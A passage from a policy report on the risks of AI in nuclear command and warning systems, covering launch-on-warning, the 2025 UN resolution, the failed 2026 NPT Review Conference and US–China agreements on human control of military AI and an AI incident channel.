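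This calculation leaves out deterrence. If a state's readiness to fire on warning discourages attacks, giving it up makes an attack more likely. This risk matters less for a state with many submarines at sea. Ending that readiness would also do more to prevent the state's own mistakes than to reassure its rival, which cannot see whether a launch plan has been withdrawn.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

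Official agreements have mostly dealt with the danger of delegating launch decisions to machines. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement does not cover interference or forgery, because a human would still be making the decision if a president ordered a strike based on radar data corrupted by an intruder and a forged declaration of war.

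The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted in December 2025, goes somewhat further. It demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system, and it urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they will ensure this. Its preamble expresses concern that AI systems are open to "exploitation or intrusion" and could produce misleading outputs that lead to nuclear use. But it asks each state only to control its own systems, without asking it to refrain from interfering with other states' systems, and it does not mention forged messages.

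The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear weapons state abstained or voted against.

These votes more likely reflect the governments' unwillingness to let other states set rules for their nuclear forces than a desire to have machines launch weapons. The United States had affirmed human control a year earlier, and the resolution records a similar British and French policy.

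The 2026 Review Conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, produced no agreed text on delegation, interference or forgery. It ended in May after four weeks and was the third in a row to fail, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

The immediate cause of the failure to reach consensus was apparently a dispute over references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States wanted to include, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Negotiators had already dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command from the draft. InDepthNews reported that Russia alone had opposed the passage in earlier versions.

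On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command and warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

Donald Trump and Xi extended the idea of human control beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, saying neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". Neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir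 Putin also announced agreements on nuclear risks that month, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Those agreements could be more directly relevant to interference, depending on their terms.

An earlier summit, held in Washington in September 2026, may prove more useful against intrusion and forgery. The United States and China agreed there to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November.

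Neither step forbids anything. But if Chinese engineers found an AI-assisted intruder in a warning network, they could use the incident channel to send the kind of notice the joint study proposed. The notice would help only if the officials who received it were allowed to discuss operations their government keeps secret and answered within minutes or hours.
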